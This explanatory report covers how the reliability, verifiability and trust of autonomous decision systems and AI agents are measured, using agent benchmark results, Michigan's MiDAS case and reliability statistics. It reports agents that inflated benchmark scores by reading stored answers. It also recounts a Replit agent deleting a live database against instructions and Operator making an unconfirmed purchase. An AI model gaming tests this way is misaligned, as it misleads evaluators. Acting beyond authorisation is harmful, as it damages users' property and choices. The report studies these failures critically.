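# Measuring trust, reliability and verifiability in autonomous decision systems

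## What do trust, reliability and verifiability mean for a system that decides on its own?

An autonomous decision system makes decisions that take effect without a person approving each one. Such systems approve loans, place trades, steer aircraft and carry out software tasks. Some follow a few fixed rules. Others are AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a task in many steps. Reliability usually means how often the system makes the right decision, verifiability means whether someone could find out when it makes a wrong one, and trust means how much confidence people place in it. Anyone who buys or supervises such a system, or has to live with its decisions, has reason to ask about all three. People often use one of these words in place of another.

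Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of decisions. Verifiability is how far, and with how much effort, someone other than the system can establish that its decisions are correct. It depends on the system and also on who is checking, what records they have and how much time they have. Trust is a person's attitude that a system will serve their goals when they are exposed to its errors. Each can change without the others changing. For example, a manager may trust a system more after reading a favorable review, even though its error rate has not changed.

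### Degrees of autonomy

Researchers have graded automation into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment to the SAE levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. Four levels are enough for most purposes.

| Degree of autonomy | What the system does | What the person does |
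|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends a decision | Decides |
| Approval of each action | Prepares the action and waits | Accepts or refuses every one |
| Supervision by exception | Acts alone, except in cases that meet set conditions | Handles only those cases |
| No supervision | Acts alone on everything | At most reads the logs later or switches the system off |

Only the last two rows describe autonomous decision systems in the sense above. Published scales divide the range of autonomy differently. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has levels for recommending, acting after approval and acting alone within set bounds, and a further level for agents that delegate part of their authority to other agents. It also distinguishes autonomy from permission. Two agents may both have permission to issue refunds while only one can do so without waiting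 for a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver steps in when the agent fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets a condition set by the user. The observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

The same paper lists an open problem for the approver level: how to keep users from drifting into "meaningless approvals". Suppose a company runs a payments agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day (pay, hold or refuse) and gets 0.2% of them wrong, which is 20 errors a day. If a clerk spent 30 seconds approving each decision, the work would take about 83 hours a day and require more than ten full-time clerks. With only two clerks, each decision would get about six seconds. The clerks would still formally approve every action, but this is probably closer to no supervision.

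Papers disagree somewhat about whether any system at the top of these scales exists yet. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that fully autonomous AI agents are not in operation, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* places two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at its observer level. The two seem to differ mainly over scope. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* reserves full autonomy for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight, which excludes programs that do one job unsupervised. Such programs are not new, though, and most of the real evidence below comes from one of them.

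In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to decide whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. In many cases no staff took part. The agency stopped these automated decisions in August 2015. The next month, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, a federal Department of Labor official warned the agency that an automated system was not allowed to determine fraud. By contrast, Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps employees at another Michigan department review food-assistance cases line by line before benefits are paid.

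### Reliability, and what an error rate leaves out

Software reliability is described with probabilities, even though a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time until someone fixes the fault. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) explains that the uncertainty comes from not knowing which inputs will arrive next or where the remaining faults are, so failures turn up at random as the program is used. Reliability can therefore change while the program stays the same. If the payments agent has a 0.2% error rate in an ordinary month and the company then takes on a few hundred new suppliers, the old figure describes conditions that no longer hold.

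*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, adopts an international standard that agrees with this engineering sense and defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The Bureau of Indian Standards cites ISO/IEC 22989, which instead defines reliability as a "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". This definition is closer to consistency, the degree to which a system gives the same result when a task is repeated, which is of little use on its own. MiDAS worked through logic trees, which are chains of fixed rules. As Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) summarises the litigation, claimants received a fraud finding if they did not return a questionnaire or if they ticked certain multiple-choice answers. Rules like these give the same answer to the same file every time,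 but that answer was very often wrong.

Even if the payments agent's 0.2% error rate is accurate, it doesn't show which payments fail. The 20 daily errors might be spread evenly across all suppliers. Or the agent might make 50 payments a day to first-time suppliers and get 20 of them wrong, a 40% error rate, while getting the other 9,950 payments right. The overall error rate is 0.2% in both cases, but in the second, the errors affect only first-time suppliers.

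The error rate also doesn't measure how severe the errors are. A system that makes twenty payments one day late has the same error rate as one that makes nineteen payments late and transfers $300,000 to a fraudster, but the second does more harm. NIST asks those who measure reliability to consider that some failures do more harm than others, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that users class failures by their consequences and care little about the cause.

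A measured error rate, including the 0.2% here, depends on how thoroughly the company checks for errors. A supplier who isn't paid will call, but one who is paid twice may keep quiet. Some errors also have no immediate effect, and Littlewood and Strigini note that a computer can store a wrong value and work properly for a long time before that value causes a failure. If the agent saves a wrong account number today, nothing visible happens until that supplier's next invoice. A company that learns of errors only through complaints, and receives complaints about half of them, will count ten a day and report 0.1% instead of 0.2%.

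The published figures for MiDAS need the same care. Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93% in the cases that the computer had decided alone, when the state had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. The completed review, reported in SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (SBAM is a Michigan business association), covered more cases and gave a somewhat lower figure for the computer's findings. The agency reversed 85% of 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone, and 44% of 22,589 findings where the computer had opened the case and an investigator had then taken it up. The gap between 85% and 44% may not show the value of having a person involved, because the referred cases may have differed from the start. More importantly, these percentages cover only fraud findings that carried a penalty and that nobody had appealed. They leave out claims that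 went through without an accusation, so the error rate across everything MiDAS processed was presumably much lower.

### Verifiability depends on who is checking

A system can be reliable before anyone has the evidence to show it. Littlewood and Strigini give examples of telephone switches and aircraft software that reached very high reliability, but stress that the evidence came only afterwards, from very long use. For safety-critical systems, people need that assurance before use begins. Two systems with identical error rates can therefore differ greatly in how long it takes, and how much it costs, to find out what those rates are.

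In Michigan, the claimants had the most reason to check a fraud finding but almost no way to do so, while the agency's own reviewers could check the decisions with wage records and plenty of time. The district court held that the forms MiDAS generated did not adequately inform claimants that they were accused of fraud. Their lawyers did little better at first because, as Carr (2024) recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count for the cases with some staff involvement. Reviewers had gone through 14,454 and overturned 6,872, and in 72% of those reversals the original decision had rested on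 averaged quarterly wages. The review was still running almost two years after the switch-off.

Verifiability is also different from transparency, which NIST describes as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it. NIST adds that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, but that accuracy is harder to establish in an opaque one. The payments clerk may have a complete log of the agent's steps and still be unable to tell whether an invoice is genuine, but could find out without the log by calling the supplier.

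### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

This report takes its definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated equipment. Earlier writers had treated trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. Lee and See ordered these using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is behaviour such as accepting a system's output, using it or leaving it unchecked.

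The main rival definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treats trust as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The choice of definition matters for measurement. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because switching it on takes longer than doing the job by hand, or may use it without much trust because the workload leaves no alternative. Inferring trust directly from behaviour gives the wrong answer in both cases.

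Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, because genuine trust needs a party capable of good will or commitment, and an AI system is capable of neither. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe this argument in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* and reply that people treat these systems as things one can trust anyway, whether or not they should. That seems sufficient for measurement, since a questionnaire records what people feel, appropriate or not.

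Trustworthiness refers to the properties of a system that would justify that feeling. Everett and colleagues separate actual from perceived trustworthiness, because engineers can make a system safe but cannot determine how people perceive it. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what a system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They also describe poor resolution, in which large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. If the payments agent's error rate rose from 0.2% to 2% and the clerks trusted it about as much as before, their trust would have poor resolution, even if it had been about right at the start.

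A good system can go unused. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Parasuraman and Riley, who named this neglect "disuse" in 1997, found that false alarms were a common cause. Suppose a fraud detector catches 99% of fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and 10 payments in 10,000 are fraudulent. It will raise about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones. Although the detector is right about 99% of payments, about ten of every eleven alarms are false, so the clerks who check them may well stop looking.

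MiDAS had the opposite mismatch. It was unreliable, and its findings took effect without anyone checking them first. The agency's director testified that she had been unaware of any "issues" with the system. A lawyer at the agency testified that nobody had acted on his recommendation against the decision trees for fraud. The automatic findings stopped after staff warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often. By then, according to Carr's figures, it had wrongly accused about 40,000 people. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for roughly 3,000 of them.

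Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so neither more nor less reliance is always better. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that going along with an accurate system does not count as appropriate reliance. A clerk who approves everything the payments agent proposes will agree with all 9,980 correct decisions each day but catch none of the 20 errors.

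### What it takes to validate a measure

Each of these ideas has measures: error rates and consistency scores for agents, questionnaires for trust, and counts of accepted advice for reliance. Each measure needs its own supporting evidence before anyone should rely on it.

A measure is repeatable if it gives about the same result when applied again to something that has not changed. Suppose an auditor estimates the payments agent's error rate from 500 randomly chosen decisions. If the true rate is 0.2%, such samples will contain one error on average, but about 37% of them will contain none and about 8% will contain three or more. Two auditors could therefore check the same agent in the same week and report 0% and 0.6%, even if both did their work properly.

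Construct validity is evidence that a measure captures what it is named after. Everett and colleagues point out that many trust questionnaires ask people both whether they trust a system and whether it is reliable, so a high score may partly reflect a judgement of performance. They raise a similar doubt about the trust game, an experiment in which one player gives money to another, who decides how much to return. Some researchers have made an AI system the second player, but an AI system probably does not value money as a person does, so it is unclear what the amounts given to it measure.

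Predictive validity is evidence that a measure forecasts later outcomes, such as failures or behaviour. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either. In this study, the trust ratings did not predict which kind of adviser influenced people more.

A measure can pass one of these tests and fail another. The number of complaints from suppliers is highly repeatable, since any two clerks counting the same inbox will get the same total. It may also predict the help desk's workload next month quite well. But it has poor construct validity as a measure of the payments agent's errors, because it leaves out nearly everyone who was overpaid.

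## How is the reliability of an AI agent measured?

Most published tests of AI agents report accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly, usually after one attempt at each. Agents with the same accuracy can differ in how consistently they solve the same task. Suppose a steady agent solves the same 90% of tasks every time and never solves the other 10%, while an erratic agent has a 0.9 chance of success on each attempt at any task. Both average 90% accuracy. If someone picks a task at random and runs it five times, the steady agent has a 0.90 chance of succeeding all five times, compared with 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, for the erratic agent.

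If an agent fails the same tasks every time, its operator can identify those tasks and either fix the cause or hand them to a person. An erratic agent can fail on any task, including one it completed yesterday. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy does not show this difference, and they propose twelve further measures.

Two older scores also use repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. With five attempts, the erratic agent scores 0.99999 on pass@5 and 0.59 on pass^5, and the steady agent scores 0.90 on both. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several drafts and keep one that works. The payments agent from the previous section gets only one try at each payment, so pass^k is closer to what its owner needs to know. The Working Prototype's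 *build for reliability* recounts an early result from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. Success fell from under 50% on a single attempt to under 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts.

Pass^k mixes ability with consistency, since an agent that consistently fails every task scores zero. Outcome consistency is meant to measure consistency separately. It is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task over repeated runs. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent therefore scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0.8², or 0.64. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

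### Twelve measures in four groups

Rabanser and colleagues based their four groups of reliability measures on concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves across repeated runs under the same conditions, and robustness is how well it copes when conditions change. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, which they define narrowly, covers how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how much harm could follow. Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

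| Group | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps to insert, delete or replace to turn one run's sequence into another's |
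| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool names |
| Robustness | Wording | The same ratio after paraphrasing the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the calibration error |
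| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher stated confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, among tasks that had one |

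Evaluators calculate the calibration error by sorting tasks into bands of similar stated confidence. In each band, they take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the actual success rate. They then average these differences, weighting each band by its share of the tasks.

An agent's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding which answers to check. This happens when an agent is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer. Suppose a second agent is also right 70% of the time, but states 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its calibration error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.125, so its calibration score is 0.875. But a clerk who checked only its low-confidence answers would catch every error. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.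 Subtracted from 1 so that higher is better, it is 0.97 for the second agent and 0.79 for the first.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability (measured by the Brier score alone). They report safety separately because severe violations are rare and an average can hide them. An agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and does something catastrophic on the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99, and averaging that in would raise its overall score. They propose treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint on use.

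That keeps safety from being hidden in the overall score, but the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks also gets 0.99. A company choosing between these two agents would have to look at the violations themselves.

### What fifteen models scored

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. They used 165 questions from GAIA that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund, after discarding 24 that other researchers had found to be faulty. Their protocol calls for five runs of each task under identical conditions. They set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the output, to zero for models that allowed it.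 Agents that run at a higher temperature in practice may be less consistent than these results suggest.

They also repeated the tasks under altered conditions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. Software renamed data fields, changed date formats, and injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls with probability 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o then checked the record of the run for broken rules.

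The paper's main finding is that overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months while accuracy climbed steadily. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the accompanying online table of results, gives averages over both task sets. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability does lag behind, but by less than these ranges suggest, because the improvement looks small partly due to the scale. From the lowest-ranked agent to the highest-ranked, the share of failed tasks falls by 70%, from 83.3% to 25.4%, while the shortfall from a perfect reliability score falls by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13.

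Most of the improvement in reliability came on τ-bench, where agents work with a fixed set of tools and rules. Reliability barely improved on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives the model a consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA. The page suggests that open-ended web tasks offer more ways to fail, though it doesn't rule out other differences between the two tests as a cause.

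Princeton's pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* allow a closer comparison of two recent models with an early one.

| Measure, on 26 τ-bench tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
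| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier score | 0.380 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Robustness to wording | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy nearly quadrupled from the oldest model to the newest, while outcome consistency barely changed. The consistency figures are coarse, however, because they appear to come from three runs of 26 tasks. The three accuracies match 16, 47 and 62 successes in 78 attempts, and none of them is possible with the 130 attempts that five runs would give. If there were three runs, the consistency scores imply that seven, six and five tasks had mixed results, so GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2 in consistency is a difference of one task.

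Using so few runs also makes an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. The erratic agent from the start of this section has a true outcome consistency of 0.64, but with three runs per task it would score 0.76 on average, because it would succeed in all three runs on 73% of tasks and each of those tasks would count as perfectly consistent. With five runs, the average would be 0.71.

Early versions of the paper calculated outcome consistency wrongly, so their scores can differ from the figures here, which come from the corrected version. The old formula used an estimate of variance that, for pass-or-fail results, was larger than the maximum it was divided by. Any task with mixed results therefore got a negative score, which the software set to zero. Four successes in five scored the same as three in five, whereas the corrected formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04 respectively. Princeton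 credits four readers with spotting the mistake.

Calibration improved much more clearly. Earlier models often stated high confidence in tasks they had failed, while the confidence of newer ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models, matches their actual success rates more closely. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and got worse for some recent models. A model with good calibration but poor discrimination can estimate its overall success rate quite well without being able to identify which tasks it got wrong.

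Even the τ-bench gains are less impressive than they look, because the Brier score rises with accuracy. An agent with GPT-5.5's accuracy that stated 79.5% confidence every time would score 0.837, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 0.844. The equivalent score for GPT-5.2 is 0.761, which is higher than the 0.695 it achieved. GPT-5.5's discrimination of 0.720 is probably more informative for someone deciding which decisions to check by hand. It means that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure 72% of the time.

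Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults, but the test was easier than its 20% fault injection rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so about 2% of calls reach the agent as failures. Models were less robust to paraphrased instructions, particularly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search.

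Agents also tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. The change in order can matter to an auditor who has to follow what happened, even when the final result is right. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. One proposed explanation is that larger models have more ways of solving a task, and so vary more between runs.

Newer models broke far fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one in 64% of its τ-bench runs and GPT-5.5 in about 6%. Across all models, the most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong amount of money, such as an incorrect charge or refund.

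### Will more capable agents simply be reliable?

An agent that solved every task would be perfectly consistent and could always correctly state full confidence. One might therefore expect reliability problems to disappear as models improve, even if no one measured reliability separately.

The arithmetic partly supports this objection. For a given average accuracy a, outcome consistency cannot fall below (2a − 1)². The minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues describe their dimensions as independent of raw capability, but outcome consistency and the Brier score are only partly independent of it. Higher accuracy alone probably explains some of the improvement in reliability at the top of the table.

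The paper accepts that reliability would not need separate measurement if agents were perfectly accurate, but argues that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests as agents improve. Two agents with equal accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time and in how much a change of wording hurts their performance.

The reply is convincing for now, mainly because even very high accuracy would not show how severe the errors are. How much this matters depends on how autonomous the agent is. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work before it takes effect, but would be unacceptable as an autonomous system.

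### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a task can be before the agent's success rate drops to a chosen level. It expresses task length as the time a skilled person would need. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a skilled person 30 minutes and on 50% of tasks that take four hours, its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes and its 50% time horizon is four hours.

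METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% horizon, which is shorter by definition, has also grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that it doubles about every 4.2 months.

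An 80% horizon is in one sense a stricter test of reliability, but it still averages over tasks. It doesn't distinguish an agent that always solves the same 80% of half-hour tasks and fails the rest from one that solves every such task 80% of the time. Both levels are also far below what many autonomous systems need. The payments agent is right 99.8% of the time, and measuring a 99.8% horizon would require enough tasks to observe very rare failures, which the next section discusses.

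### What can go wrong with the scores

If a test's answer key contains errors, even a perfect agent will be scored incorrectly. Princeton scored GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on the τ-bench airline tasks with and without the 24 faulty ones. On all 50 tasks, the model had an accuracy of 51.6% and a calibration score of 0.676 (*GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*). On the 26 clean tasks, its accuracy was 67.7% and its calibration score was 0.810 (*GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*).

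Part of the difference may be that the discarded tasks were harder. But a wrong answer key also directly worsens measured calibration, because an agent that solves a task and says it is confident appears overconfident when the key marks it wrong. Across the models, consistency did not reliably improve on the clean tasks, which makes sense because a wrong key can mark the same answer wrong every time.

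Programming tests have the same problem. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and concluded that it no longer had value as a measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder report that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores rather than lowering them.

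Agents can also inflate their scores by looking up the answers. Princeton's team discovered that its test software had stored the correct GAIA answers in a directory that agents could read. Agents had also visited websites that host copies of the answers. The team blocked both routes before producing its latest results. An agent that looked up every answer would appear accurate and consistent, but neither score would predict its performance on real work.

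Scoring safety raises a separate difficulty because a language model, GPT-4o, decides whether an agent broke a rule and how serious the violation was. The paper acknowledges that this brings its own reliability concerns. The conversion into severity weights is also lenient. GPT-4o's instructions describe scores of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity and give exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula counts those scores as medium, with half the maximum weight.

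The overall score depends on the chosen weights. Rabanser and colleagues weight consistency, robustness and predictability equally and acknowledge that this choice is subjective. In their table, the agent ranked sixth overall has the highest predictability score, so a company that planned to act on an agent's stated confidence might reasonably prefer it to the five ranked above it. Consistency is also not always desirable. Someone who asks an agent for new ideas wants different answers on different days, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out measures that conflict with the agent's purpose.

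A larger worry is construct validity, which is whether a score measures what its name says it does. Claude 3 Haiku failed about four out of five τ-bench tasks but still received an overall reliability score of 0.70. It was fairly consistent, mostly in failing, and its already low accuracy changed little under altered conditions. A score of 0.70 therefore does not mean that the agent has a 70% chance of doing what is required.

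Rabanser and colleagues argue that the engineering definition of reliability does not yet transfer to AI agents because an agent may receive almost any request, its surroundings keep changing, and people disagree about what counts as a failure. They present their measures as a practical start while researchers work out the necessary definitions.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if it states what counts as failure, the conditions it covers and the evidence behind it. They would count it as a failure if an agent reaches a correct answer through invalid reasoning, and as a success if an agent with incomplete information stops to ask a person. A test that checks only the final answer misses both cases. They also argue that evidence about one configuration may no longer hold after the model, instructions or tools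 change.

Some evidence suggests that such changes matter in practice. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.6 with its predecessor on a set of business workflows and reports that some got worse after the upgrade. In two-thirds of those, the newer model either wrote a wrong value or took surplus actions, such as opening a duplicate ticket. Toloka sells data and evaluation services, and it cannot rule out an unannounced change in how the model was served between its tests. The other eleven upgrades it checked all improved results, so this was an exception. Still, thorough testing of the older model would not have revealed the duplicate tickets.

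The weakest point is predictive validity, or whether the scores predict failures in use. Rabanser and colleagues examine three past incidents: an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. They name relevant measures for each incident and conclude that testing could have found the weakness before release. That is plausible, but they matched the measures to known failures and report no scores for the three systems. A real test would score many agents before release and then count how often each one fails in use.

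Such a test requires data on how much each agent was used, which Pan and colleagues note that incident reports rarely record. Ten reported failures are a rate of 1 in 100 if an agent has made a thousand decisions, but 1 in a million if it has made ten million.

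## How much testing does a claim of high reliability need?

Suppose the company wants to claim that its payments agent gets fewer than one decision in a million wrong. It checks a long run of decisions and finds no errors. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a worse agent would have been to make no errors in the same run.

If the agent errs with probability p on each decision, and the decisions are independent, its chance of making n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error probability is below p, the company needs an error-free run long enough that this chance is only 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. Claiming fewer than one error in a million therefore requires about 3 million decisions without an error, which would take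 the payments agent 300 days. Claiming it with 99% confidence requires about 4.6/p decisions, which would take 460 days.

The same numbers appear in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the standard. For the strictest class of protection system, which is allowed to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, the table gives 300,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence, which is 3/p for p = 1/100,000.

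The 95% means that an agent with an error rate of one in a million or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes is 95% likely to be good enough, because that also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test.

Even an agent with a quarter of the claimed error rate would fail this test about half the time, making at least one error in 3 million decisions. If it makes one error, the company can keep testing the unchanged agent, but it then needs about 4.7/p decisions in total, which takes 474 days.

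### A billion to one

Some aircraft equipment has to meet far stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. The average time to the first failure is then ten hours divided by one billionth, or 10¹⁰ hours. That is over a million years with one test copy, about 114,000 years with ten and 114 years with 10,000. They add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target would take about 340 years even with 10,000 copies.

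Engineers usually fix each bug they find during testing, so the program improves. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If the same trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But each successive bug causes failures more rarely, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. The figures for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

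The extrapolation also assumes that every fix helps. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that if the latest change made the program much worse, a growth model can't show it until the next failure occurs. A safety claim always concerns the version after the latest change. Zhao and colleagues still find these models useful for planning tests when failures are frequent.

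Another idea is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion (3p², where p is each version's failure rate). Testers can calculate this rate without observing a joint failure. At one input a second, the system would then have about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

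Experiments have contradicted the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would produce. Programmers working separately can make the same mistake on the same hard case, and all of them inherit any mistake in the requirements. Redundancy can still help, though much less than it would if failures were independent. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data by Hatton, who estimated that voting among three versions cut failures by a factor of five to nine. With independent failures, the factor would be several hundred at the experiment's average failure rate of 0.0007.

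A short test can't show whether more reliable programs fail independently either. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent and that the system was hundreds of times safer than it is. A company that adds a second AI agent to check its payments agent faces the same problem. If each agent misses 0.2% of bad payments, and their misses are independent, only four bad payments in a million get past both, but a well-forged invoice may fool both agents.

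Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli. They were concerned that certifiers required less than one failure in a billion hours and then accepted evidence that fell short, because nobody could demonstrate such reliability. They argued that society could instead refuse to use such a system, use it while openly acknowledging that confidence in it is limited, or set a weaker requirement and debate the acceptable risk as a political question.

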